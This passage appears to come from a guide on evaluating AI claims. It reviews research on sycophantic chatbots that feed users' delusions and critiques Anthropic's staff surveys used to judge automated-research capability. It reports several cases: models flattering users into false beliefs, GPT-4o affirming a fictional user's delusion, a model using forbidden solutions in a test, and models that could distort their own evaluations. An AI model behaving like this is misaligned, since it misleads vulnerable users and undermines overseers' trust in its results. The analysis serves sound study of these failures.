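3. The bot reports one fact. Under the impartial rule, it picks one of the two at random and reports it accurately. Under the sycophantic rule, it gives whichever report would most increase the user's belief in the opinion she has just stated, whether or not the report is true. It follows the sycophantic rule with probability π and the impartial rule otherwise.
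4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule. A "naive" user assumes that the bot is always impartial.

The bot only supports what the user has just said, whichever answer that is. But as her belief in one answer grows, she states it more often, so the bot supports it more often.

Chandra and colleagues define a delusional spiral as a conversation in which the user's belief in the false answer increases. They call it catastrophic if she becomes at least 99% confident in that answer within 100 rounds, the length they set for the conversation.

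The arithmetic for a naive user is short. A report that points towards danger has a probability of 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe, so its likelihood ratio is 1.5. If she starts at 50% and receives five such reports, her odds and her confidence become

$$1.5^5 \approx 7.6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{7.6}{1 + 7.6} \approx 0.88$$

A sycophantic bot can support a user's fear of vaccines without saying anything false. If each fact has a 40% chance of pointing towards danger, an impartial bot would report one that does in 40% of rounds. A sycophantic bot with two facts to choose from can do so in 64%, because the chance that at least one of them points towards danger is 1 − (3/5)². If the user keeps stating the same fear, the chance that the first five reports all support it is about 11% with the sycophantic bot and 1% with the impartial one.

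Over many rounds, the evaluator will receive more reports for the false answer than against it, even though the facts as a whole favour the true answer. A surplus of twelve reports is enough to make her 99% confident in the false answer.

Her mistake is to treat a selected fact as a random one. If she knew that the bot always chose a true fact to suit her, she would give each supporting report a ratio of 0.84/0.64, or about 1.3, and five of them would take her to 80% instead of 88%. She would also give much more weight to a report that went against her, because the bot would give one only when both facts went against her. Such a report should multiply the odds of the true answer by 2.25.

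### What happens when users know, or bots must be truthful

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations at each of eleven sycophancy rates (π) from 0 to 1. With naive users, catastrophic spirals were very rare when the bot was impartial (π = 0) but significantly more common at every higher rate, even 0.1. When the bot was always sycophantic, half of the users became 99% sure of the false answer. A bot that made up claims at random also caused spirals, but fewer than one that made them up to please the user.

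Restricting the bot to true statements led to fewer spirals but did not eliminate them. Their rate still rose with π and was significantly above the impartial baseline from π = 0.1 upward.

The researchers then simulated an "informed" user, who knew that the bot might be sycophantic but not how often (π). She initially considered every value of π equally likely and learned about the bot and the vaccines together. She spiraled much less often, but still significantly more often than the baseline when the bot could invent facts and π was between 0.1 and 0.5. At higher values, she soon noticed that the bot agreed with everything and stopped relying on it.

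When an informed user talked to a bot restricted to true statements, the rate was significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2. This bot was more dangerous for her than one that invented facts. The researchers suggest this is because selective truth leaves fewer statistical traces than invention.

The risk to the informed user is small, however. If she starts at even odds and her assumptions about bots are correct, her chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in a falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the values of π she considers possible. This limit holds for the same reason that fair bets rarely multiply a stake a hundredfold. The simulations therefore show that awareness can leave some extra risk even for a perfect reasoner, not that it is useless. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a tiny rate would affect many people among a billion users.

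Awareness may help real people less than it helps this ideal user, since warning labels did not reliably reduce a flattering chatbot's influence on real people.

### The model's assumptions and a later extension

The simulated user has an advantage over a real evaluator because she knows exactly how strongly each fact bears on the question and gets new, independent facts every round. Brooks's reality checks mostly brought no new facts. But she is also at a disadvantage because she can't look anything up, ask a friend or end the conversation. The bot's rate of sycophancy also stays the same for all 100 rounds, whereas a real model's may change as the conversation gets longer.

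Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, replaced the rounds with a belief that moves continuously, and added the user's liking for flattery. They measure belief by its log-odds $L$, which is zero at even odds and positive when the user leans towards the false answer. For a user with no prior leaning either way, and without outside evidence, their equation simplifies to

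$$\frac{dL}{dt} = aL - 2r \sinh L$$

The term with $r$ pulls the belief back towards even odds, and $aL$ pushes it away. The coefficient $a$ is how much the bot echoes the user multiplied by how much the user responds to being echoed. If $a$ is below $2r$, the user returns to being undecided. Above that threshold, a slight lean in either direction grows until the belief settles. For example, if $r = 0.5$, the threshold is 1, and $a = 1.5$ leaves the user about 84% confident in one answer or the other.

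The extension also makes a settled belief hard to change. Weak outside evidence against it lowers the user's confidence a little, but she still favours the same answer. Evidence above a certain strength reverses the belief. This resembles the case of Brooks, who stayed convinced through weeks of unanswered emails and then changed his mind after one blunt reply.

Ghosh and colleagues are more optimistic about awareness, but only because they define an informed user as someone whose response to flattery is close to zero, which makes $a$ close to zero as well. This assumes that awareness works, which is what Chandra and colleagues set out to test. The extension is consistent with the earlier model on bots that select true facts to suit the user. That selection adds its own feedback, so it can trap even a user who is indifferent to flattery.

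Neither paper fitted its equations to data from real users, so the threshold is a qualitative prediction about the process, and evaluators can't use it to work out how many hours are safe. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) instead built a model from the chat logs of people who had shown delusional thinking, in which influence accumulates and fades during a conversation.

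### How a model's answer changes with the conversation

A reality check would still be useful if the model could judge the idea independently of the earlier conversation. Researchers can test this by asking the same question with and without that conversation. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as a change in what a model states or does after context accumulates.

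Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, ran such a test on five models. One researcher first played a fictional user, Lee, who became convinced during a long conversation with GPT-5 that the world was a computer simulation. The team then gave each model the same worrying messages from Lee with no earlier conversation, after the first 50 turns, and after all 116 turns. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting the delusion, and for protective behaviour, such as questioning it or suggesting outside help.

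GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 at the first message to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116. Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.90 to 2.08 over the whole conversation. Grok 4.1 Fast already scored 1.65 at the first message, and its scores did not change significantly.

Two models became more protective. GPT-5.2's safety score rose from 1.71 at the first message to 2.71 after 50 turns, as it began to treat Lee's earlier statements as signs of illness. Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 1.96 to 2.79, then fell to 2.47 after the full conversation.

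After the full conversation, the researchers also had Lee ask whether he was unwell. GPT-4o assured him that the glitches were real. Gemini 3 Pro accepted the simulation as meaningful but also advised him to carry on with ordinary life. When the researchers instead revealed that the conversation was a test and asked Gemini to assess it, Gemini replied that it had reinforced Lee's delusions. It could criticize the conversation accurately, but it didn't do so when Lee asked the question a worried user would ask.

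The study covers one fictional user and mostly one reply per combination of model, message and length. The later turns were also more extreme than the earlier ones, so the results can't separate the effect of length from that of content. The raters did not know which model had written a reply, but they knew how much conversation preceded it, which could have influenced their scores.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses real conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The Stanford-led team selected 589 excerpts of up to about 20 messages, replayed them to newer models and had a model judge check the replies for 16 kinds of behaviour. The judge's labels matched human labels about 78% of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

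Newer models did better on some measures. GPT-4o showed delusion-related behaviour in about 50% of its replies, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 almost never helped with harm and discouraged it in 63% of the relevant replies. But its sycophancy rate, about 21%, was no better than the much older GPT-4 Turbo's. Among the Claude models, Opus 4.7 encouraged a personal bond more often (27.0%) than the smaller Haiku 4.5 (13.6%). Extra reasoning before answering made little difference.

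Comparing the models with the chatbots in the original conversations is unfair because the team picked stretches that contained bad replies. Even a rerun of the same model should look better on average. All the models showed less delusional, sycophantic, bond-building and harm-assisting behaviour than the original chatbots. GPT-4o scored 50% on delusion-related behaviour in the rerun, against 86% for the original replies, most of which also came from GPT-4o. Some models discouraged harm less often than the original chatbots. GPT-4 Turbo discouraged it in 13.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 25.0% in the original conversations.

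Moore and colleagues also lengthened the conversation history. For GPT-5.4, each additional 100 earlier messages raised delusion-related behaviour and lowered the rate of discouraging harm, each by about four percentage points. With 350 more messages, replies to people who expressed suicidal thoughts failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that GPT-5.2 became safer as the conversation went on, but the models and the comparisons were different. GPT-5.2 improved mainly between seeing an isolated first message and seeing 50 turns that made Lee's condition obvious. GPT-5.4 had already seen part of a troubled conversation before the researchers added older messages, which may have contained more of the chatbot's encouragement than new warning signs. More history may help a model recognise a problem at first, then make it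 more likely to continue in the direction the conversation was already going.

When someone asks also matters. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent fifteen models the same 30 messages, one for each day, from a fictional user who gradually became psychotic. The three Claude 4.5 models began to describe his state in clinical terms between days 3 and 6, and two versions of GPT-5.1 did so on days 7 and 14. Six other models took until day 21 or later, and four never did.

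The two GPT-5.1 models recognised the problem but never advised the user to stop talking to them. Early recognition isn't always better, since the researchers judged that Claude Haiku 4.5 suggested a medical explanation too soon. Each model had only one conversation, so another run might give different dates.

An evaluator can't tell from a model's score in such studies alone whether its reality checks are safe. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions less than GPT-4o but rarely pushed back against the user. Results also differed between the ordinary chat interface and the version for software developers, and between tests of the same model at different times.

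### Asking in a new conversation

The evaluator can at least remove the history by putting the claim to a model in a new conversation. A new chat may still draw on old ones, because ChatGPT's memory feature is on by default, so the evaluator should switch off memory and any personal instructions first. Then they can take these steps:

1. Write the claim as one sentence that could be false. "This framework changes everything" is too vague to check. "This method recovers messages encrypted with standard software" is not.
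2. Leave out who had the idea, how long they worked on it, how they feel about it and what another model thought of it.
3. Include everything needed to judge the claim, such as the full method or the lease. A summary of what the method can supposedly do leaves the model judging only how likely the story sounds.
4. Ask for the strongest reasons for and against, then for a verdict, and save the first answer. Arguing with it would start to build up a new history.
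5. Repeat the question in several new conversations, some with a slight lean towards the claim and some with a slight lean against it.

The last step follows a suggestion by Ghosh and colleagues. If the model's verdict changes with the way the evaluator leans, the model is agreeing with them, and they should disregard its verdict on this claim. The verdict can be wrong even if it stays the same.

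Starting without the history can also remove warning signs. In the tests with Lee, GPT-5.2 sometimes treated his opening message as philosophy or metaphor, and identified the danger only when it had more of the conversation. A new conversation is therefore a good way to check a claim, but a poor way to tell whether the person making it is all right. Someone who is sleeping badly, skipping meals or hiding the conversation from others should talk to a person they trust or a doctor, whatever the verdict on the claim.

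### Why a second model is only partly independent

Consulting another company's model does not always help, although Gemini did break Brooks's belief. The reporters gave Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash excerpts of his conversation with ChatGPT, each with fewer than 20 messages of context. Wherever these models entered the conversation, they responded much as ChatGPT had. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and had not eaten that day, both confirmed his breakthrough and encouraged him to eat.

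This test was informal, but it suggests that starting a new conversation helped Brooks more than switching to another company's model did. An evaluator who pastes the whole transcript into a second model and asks for its opinion loses most of the benefit of starting fresh.

Even in a new conversation, two models may make the same mistake. Developers train them on much of the same public text and often use people's ratings in similar ways, so a common misconception or a preference for impressive language can affect both. In the spreadsheet study described earlier, models from three families sometimes made the same mistake.

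A second model's agreement is weaker evidence when the two models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each model endorses 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. An endorsement from one model multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 4.5. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, an endorsement from the other would multiply the odds by 4.5 again. But suppose that, among the claims the first model endorsed, the second endorses 90% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones. Its agreement then multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.6, or 1.5.

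In the same example, a rejection by the second model quadruples the odds that the claim is false. After one model has endorsed a claim, disagreement from another can therefore be stronger evidence than agreement. A rejection isn't conclusive, though, because a model may reject a true claim just because it sounds unlikely. Gemini was right about Brooks's discovery, but it based its answer on his description and had not tested the method.

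### Finding a test that could fail

The evaluator can also use the new conversation to ask what they would observe if the claim were false. Before running the test, they should write down which result would count as a failure, and by when. Someone who decides afterwards can explain away almost any result. When Lee asked for experiments in an opening message, GPT-5.2 rejected the simulation theory but offered some perceptual tests to disprove it. Nicholls and colleagues point out that a person who already believed the theory could interpret the results to fit it.

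The model also shouldn't run the test or report the result. Terence Tao, a mathematician the reporters consulted about Brooks's formulas, warned that a language model asked for code to verify something will often cheat. For a claim about breaking encryption, a friend could encrypt a random sentence with standard software, keep the key and hand over only the encrypted file. Luck couldn't plausibly produce the right sentence, so the method passes if it recovers the sentence by the agreed date and fails if it doesn't, however convincing the explanation.

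Evaluators can do the same with beliefs about the model itself. Suppose that after a month of work on leases, an evaluator is convinced that the model spots 95% of hidden conditions, while a colleague thinks the figure is 70%. The colleague prepares 20 new leases with one hidden condition in each, and they agree that the model must find at least 18 to pass. It has about a 92% chance of passing if the evaluator is right and a 3.5% chance if the colleague is. Passing would multiply the odds in the evaluator's favour by about 26, roughly as much as eight independent reports that each multiply the odds by 1.5. Failing would divide the odds by about 13, whereas a reality check that always ends in reassurance can't lower them.

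When a claim has no quick test, the evaluator needs someone who knows the subject. That person should receive the claim and the supporting work without the story of how the claim came about. Brooks's friend heard the story as it unfolded, and the excitement drew him in too. Tao judged the mathematics and said the formulas blurred precise technical terms with looser meanings of the same words, and others could check this. If no expert replies, the evaluator should treat the claim as untested and not ask the model what the silence means.

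## Relying on staff who use the model every day

An expert who has never used a model can still check its mathematics or its reading of a lease. It is harder to find someone equally detached to judge whether the model could do a researcher's job, because the people who have watched it work for weeks use it every day, and many of them also work for the company that built it.

Developers used to rely more on fixed tests to judge whether a model could replace a researcher. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a set of research and engineering tasks with a pass mark for each, and failing them was good evidence that a model could not. Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of them, according to the *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic released with the model in February. One task was to speed up a piece of low-level code. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300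 times faster, and the model made it 427 times faster with an experimental set of tools.

Passing such tests doesn't show that a model can replace a researcher, whose job also involves vague instructions, changing priorities and projects that last for weeks. Anthropic therefore based its decision mainly on the opinions of staff who had used Opus 4.6 for their own work.

### Sixteen answers

Anthropic's safety policy required extra safeguards for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. To help decide whether Opus 4.6 had reached this threshold, the company surveyed 16 of its technical staff. It asked whether there was a more than 50% chance that three months of improvements to the software and tools around the model would make it a drop-in replacement for such a researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the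 model could already do the job.

Some of the five positive answers seemed inconsistent with the same people's other answers. For example, someone might expect the model to replace a researcher but doubt that it could handle a week-long task even with human help. Others reported that the model had made them only slightly more productive. Anthropic contacted all five and reports that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. The card then gives the result as 0 of 16.

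Anthropic had good reason to follow up. The question was easy to misread because it combined a probability, a deadline and a hypothetical set of tools, and someone who gives contradictory answers has probably misread something.

But Anthropic doesn't report asking the other eleven to clarify their answers, or checking those answers for contradictions, though they could also have contained some. Several respondents felt that the model had enough "raw power" for entry-level work, and that with some human guidance it sometimes finished a week-long task in less than a day. Someone who had seen this and still answered "unlikely" may have had good reasons, such as the model's poor grasp of large codebases, or may have had a harder threshold in mind than the one in the question.

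Rechecking only the positive answers can lower the count but never raise it. Let $p$ be the share of staff who would answer yes after careful thought, and suppose that a first answer is wrong with probability $e$ in either direction. The share of positive answers is then

$$\underbrace{p(1-e) + (1-p)e}_{\text{at first}} \qquad \underbrace{p(1-e)}_{\text{after rechecking only yes}} \qquad \underbrace{p}_{\text{after rechecking everyone}}$$

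Suppose that 10 out of 20 people really think the model can do the job, and that one answer in five is wrong. At first, 10 people answer yes, eight of them correctly and two by mistake. This count is right because two others answer no by mistake. Rechecking only the people who answered yes lowers the count to eight, because it corrects the mistaken yes answers but not the mistaken no answers.

If nobody on the staff held the view, rechecking only the positive answers gives the correct result of zero. This may well have been the case at Anthropic. But that would mean the question confused 5 of its 16 respondents into first giving an answer that did not reflect their view, which is a reason to recheck the other 11 answers too.

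The follow-up may also have influenced the answers. An employee contacted about their answer learns that it attracted attention and can probably guess why. Anthropic doesn't report who contacted the five employees, what they were asked, or how many had misunderstood the question rather than changed their minds.

An organiser who has time to recheck only the "yes" or the "no" answers should probably choose the "no" answers, because overlooking a model that has crossed a safety threshold is usually worse than taking precautions too early. Anthropic limited the harm such an oversight could cause by preparing the kind of risk report that crossing the threshold would have required. It had promised to prepare such reports for its frontier models partly so that its safeguards would not depend on a subjective judgement.

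Even if the count of zero is correct, it is weak evidence. If the 16 had been a random sample of a large staff, zero would be compatible with up to about 17% of that staff holding the view. Sixteen colleagues who discuss the model with one another also provide less information than sixteen independent people.

The threshold in the question also hides some disagreement. Eleven people would all answer "unlikely" whether they each put the chance at 40% or at 1%. The card mentions respondents who felt that, with sufficiently powerful tools, Opus 4.6 would already be close to the threshold. This is consistent with the zero, because a model can be close to a threshold without crossing it, but "0 of 16" doesn't show this.

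METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It found that an internal staff survey used in the report provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR's reasons included the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the survey among the non-public evidence that the report substantially relied on.

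### Who knows the model well enough to judge it

Anthropic's earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users. For Opus 4.6, the company deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. According to a footnote in the card, the heaviest users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, so their answers could exaggerate how much of the company's research the model can do. But the footnote adds that people who have hardly used the model can't have an informed opinion.

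Heavy use can distort a judgement in other ways too. Users learn which tasks the model does well and give it more of those, so they see more successes than they would with a random selection of tasks. Repeated use alone can also raise people's ratings of a model, as in the study by Akbulut and colleagues. But heavy users have had more chances to see the model fail on long projects, and they know how to get good work out of it. A newcomer who writes poor instructions may blame the model for the result.

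Survey results can also change depending on who takes part. Staff estimated that Opus 4.6 had increased their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100% (2 times their normal productivity) and a mean of 152% (about 2.5 times). Anthropic notes that this was more modest than in its surveys of heavy users. A forum post by wunan cites a survey of such users, who reported a median of 2 times their normal productivity and a mean of more than 3 times. A reader who saw only the means might think the newer model was less helpful, when the survey had reached different people.

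One person can also change the average of a group of 16 a lot. If only one respondent gave the 700% estimate, the mean for the other 15 was about 115%. An organiser should therefore publish the individual estimates, without names, alongside how much each person uses the model and for what kind of work, so that readers can see whether heavy and light users disagree.

### When the model helps to run its own evaluation

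Staff who use a model every day also use it to evaluate the model itself. Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 4.6 card that its teams used the model extensively to debug the software used to evaluate it, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic also warns that a model with harmful goals could influence the systems meant to measure it, and that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

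Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, partly because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals. This reasoning is partly circular, because the model may have helped run some of the evaluations behind it. Tests by outside groups, including the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, reduce this circularity.

A model can distort its own evaluation without having harmful goals. For example, it might fix a grading program to accept answers in a new format, which happens to be the one it usually uses. Its score would rise, and the person approving the change would see only that an error message had disappeared. Ordinary bugs like this do occur. While testing a later model, Anthropic found a bug that had limited its models to 200,000 tokens (roughly word-sized pieces of text), even when they could handle a million.

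Models can also catch mistakes that people miss. Anthropic had Claude compare results across its automated tests, and the comparison showed that Opus 4.6 had used forbidden solutions in two parts of the low-level coding task. People had found the same problem with the previous model by reading transcripts.

It therefore makes sense to use a model to find possible problems, but not to let it decide whether it passed. An organiser can use an older model or another company's model to change the grading software, save the version from before the new model arrived, and have a person regrade a random sample of results. Developers don't always keep these roles apart. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a cybersecurity test in which the model must break into software through a particular flaw. The model being tested also judges whether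 its attempt used that flaw.

### A verdict from daily use

Two months after Opus 4.6, Anthropic completed Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a striking leap in capability. By then it had changed the threshold in its policy, which had been a model that could replace a single entry-level researcher. The new threshold was a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

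There is a case for this change, because replacing one junior employee is not necessarily dangerous in itself. But it means that Anthropic was answering a different question when it said "no" in April than when it said "no" in February.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview still includes a survey on whether the model could replace entry-level staff. One of 18 respondents thought it was already a drop-in replacement, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that a clarifying conversation would lower these numbers, as it had in February, but did not hold one. Leaving the answers alone at least avoids a one-sided correction, but Anthropic's prediction that they would fall assumes that the February follow-up revealed people's true opinions.

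If the four didn't include the one, 5 of 18 respondents (28%) gave a positive answer, compared with 31% before the follow-up in February. The share hardly changed, which is odd given how much the model had improved. The two groups may have included different people, or respondents may have raised their idea of what an entry-level researcher does. A survey this small can also detect only a very large change.

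Anthropic based its verdict mainly on its staff's experience, not on the survey. Staff had used Mythos Preview extensively in their daily work, and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, formed this judgement by talking to employees and watching their work. Anthropic considers the judgement informed but admits that its basis is hard to show to outsiders.

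Anthropic published several of the model's failures to illustrate the judgement. In one, the model wrote a technical tutorial in which the user found four factual errors, some after asking the model to check its facts. In another, it ran about 160 more experiments after it had finished optimising some code, mostly rerunning identical code to try for a lucky measurement.

An experienced researcher would learn a lot from these examples, but they can't show how often the model fails, because Claude and Anthropic's staff found them by searching internal reports of problems. Companies can just as easily collect successes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that these later models helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Both collections can be accurate without showing how the models perform on a typical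 task.

In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, some staff reported that the model had independently made major research contributions. Anthropic followed up on each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had first thought, or different. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified, and in others the full timeline made it less clear who deserved the credit.

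This is useful evidence that first impressions of a new model can be too generous. But Anthropic acknowledges that it checked only positive claims, which introduces some selection bias. Nobody reports checking whether people had also overlooked the model's contributions, such as by forgetting that an idea first appeared in its output. The published failures and the checks on successes both tend to make the model look less capable. A fairer check would take a random sample of completed projects and reconstruct what the model did in each.

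### What "four times as productive" means

Technical staff also estimated how much Mythos Preview increased their productivity compared with using no AI. Their estimates varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4x. Anthropic wrote that it took this figure seriously and that the figure matched its own experience of the model.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that nobody outside Anthropic can tell what the 4x figure means, because the company did not publish the question it asked employees or say how long they spent on it.

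Suppose a researcher spends two days using AI to finish an analysis that would have taken two days without it and a set of charts that would have taken six. They have done eight days of work in two, so they can truthfully report a gain of 4 times. But without AI they would not have made the charts, which are worth about as much to the team as half a day of their usual work. Measured by value, they produced about 2.5 days of work in two days, a gain of about 1.25 times.

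Redwood prefers to ask how much faster all employees would have to work, at everything from coding to meetings, for the company to be as well off without AI. By this measure, it guesses that the speedup at Anthropic was about 1.55 times. It has low confidence in this estimate, but thinks well-informed employees would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

The definition matters because Anthropic used the survey to judge whether AI was doubling the pace of progress. More productive staff don't speed up progress by the same factor, since researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Redwood's rough formula assumes that the computing power for experiments stays the same and that a third of progress comes simply from larger training runs. If staff work 4 times as fast, overall progress speeds up by

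$$\frac{2}{3} \times 4^{0.55} + \frac{1}{3} \approx 1.76$$

By Redwood's formula, staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast to double the pace. Anthropic estimated that doubling would require a gain of about 40 times, roughly ten times the gain it observed. Redwood is very sceptical of that figure, but its own formula is uncertain too. It considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the gain needed to double the pace ranges from about 21 times at 0.3 to 3.7 times at 0.7. At 0.7, a true gain of 4 times would be enough.

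Redwood asks Anthropic to publish the details of its surveys, or to admit if a survey was low-effort. Ideally, it wants an outside organisation to survey employees and managers at several companies. It would rather hear from employees who understand the definitions and have thought about AI forecasting than from a representative sample. Choosing such employees would reduce misunderstandings, but people with a strong interest in forecasting are also likely to have firm expectations of the model. An organiser could survey both groups and report their results separately.

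### How well people judge their own speed

In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced software developers complete 246 tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

The developers used AI tools from early 2025, so we can't learn much from the trial about how today's tools affect speed. It is still good evidence that experienced people can be wrong even about whether AI helps or hinders them. The size of the error probably depends on the tools and the work, so subtracting 40 percentage points from a newer survey's results wouldn't correct them.

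METR then tried to measure the effect of newer tools. In February, it reported that many more developers had declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI (METR, 2026). It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have affected who took part. Its measurements of the time spent on each task were unreliable for developers who ran several AI agents at once. From talking to participants, METR thought AI was likely speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but it considered its data very weak evidence of how much.

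Trials can underestimate the benefits of AI when the developers who gain most from it refuse to take part. Suppose that five developers each save 50% of their time with AI and five save 10%, an average of 30%. If four of the first five refuse, the trial finds an average of about 17%. The same preference for working with AI can make a survey of enthusiasts overestimate the benefits.

Output is another possible measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, found that under several standard economic models, this increase implied that AI coding tools had more than doubled researchers' output. But the calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

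In May, METR (2026) published a survey that asked separately about speed and value, which differ in the charts example. Estimates of speed can also miss the benefit when AI makes more valuable work possible. METR considers value closer to what matters.

METR's staff gave the lowest estimates in the survey. They knew better than most how badly the developers in the 2025 trial had misjudged their speed, which may have made their estimates more accurate. That knowledge may equally have anchored them to an outdated result, or AI may have helped less with their kind of work. Nobody measured how much each respondent had gained from AI, so we can't tell from the survey which explanation is right.

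### How Anthropic decides now

Anthropic's later decisions still depend mainly on daily use. The company judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to substituting for its research staff, according to the model's system card. It gave the same reason for Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, and added that it had seen no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI. The discussion of automated research for Mythos 5.1 reports no new staff survey and, unlike the card for Mythos Preview, quotes no specific failures.

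| Model | Threshold | Staff survey | Main reason for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Automates an entry-level researcher | 16 people, 5 positive at first, 0 after the follow-up | The survey |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Replaces all research staff or dramatically speeds up progress | 18 people, 1 "already" and 4 at even odds, no follow-up | Daily use |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | As in April | None reported | Daily use, with internal measures of progress |

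Anthropic has also added a test based on work its staff have already done. CoBench gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs, documents and internal messages from a past date. The model must find the cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved, and a model judge compares its answer with the cause they found. Unlike an opinion survey, the test has a known answer. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that. The 85% threshold is a staff judgement too, but the company has published it, so outsiders can judge later models against it.

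Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly lower on CoBench than Opus 5, although Anthropic's staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests the test may have understated the model's ability, perhaps because it ran shorter investigations. That may be right, but a test can't do much to correct people's impressions if they dismiss it whenever it disagrees with those impressions.

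METR assessed Mythos 5.1 before its release and concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects that last several weeks. METR also suspected that staff had overestimated their productivity gain from Mythos Preview. It ran a few tests of its own over ten working days, but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Its conclusion is therefore only partly independent of the staff's opinion.

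*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes a later, longer investigation in which METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

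If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it has increased the pace by a factor of about 1.8, just below the threshold of 2. With so much uncertainty, a yes-or-no verdict can depend on small choices. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public report in August put the acceleration from AI below a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just under 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. Publishing the estimate and its range would have given readers much more information than "below 2".

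METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Outsiders can't easily check whether they had. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors.

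A few days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) disputes that decision, citing METR's findings. Mowshowitz also argues that verdicts on successive models are ultimately based on general impressions, although these usually lead to good decisions.

### A procedure for staff judgement

A developer can use what its heavy users know while making their verdict easier to trust. The steps below address the weaknesses in these surveys, though nobody has tested the steps together.

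1. **Fix the question and the threshold first.** The organiser writes down which job the model would have to do, with which tools, for how long and with how much help. A few people outside the survey explain the question in their own words, which reveals misreadings before they affect the result. Respondents then give a probability instead of a yes or no. The organiser also decides in advance what result would trigger safeguards. Anthropic had no such rule for Opus 4.6 and only expected "many" positive answers from a model over the threshold, which leaves open whether 5 of 16 would have been enough.

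2. **Record answers privately.** Staff already know which model they are judging, so blinding can't help much here. But they can save their answers before they discuss them or hear what management thinks. Someone outside the company can hold the names, so that nobody has to worry about how their answer will look to a manager who wants to release the model on time.

3. **Recheck both directions equally.** The organiser draws a random sample of high and low answers and asks everyone in it the same follow-up questions, preferably through an interviewer who hasn't seen the first answers. The report gives the results before and after.

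Suppose 12 of 40 people think the model can do the job and 28 think it can't. The organiser rechecks ten from each side. Four of the ten positive answers change to negative, and one of the ten negative answers changes to positive. The corrected estimate is 12 × 0.6 + 28 × 0.1, or 10 people. Rechecking only the positive side would have given about seven.

4. **Pair opinions with measured outcomes.** Before the model attempts a set of new tasks, each respondent predicts how likely it is to complete each one. If someone gives it an 80% chance on each of 20 tasks and it completes 10, they are overrating it on this kind of work. The tasks should include some that last a week or more, since those are the ones on which the fixed tests provide the least evidence. The organiser also decides in advance what to do if the measurements and the staff disagree, so that nobody can choose the more convenient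 result afterwards.

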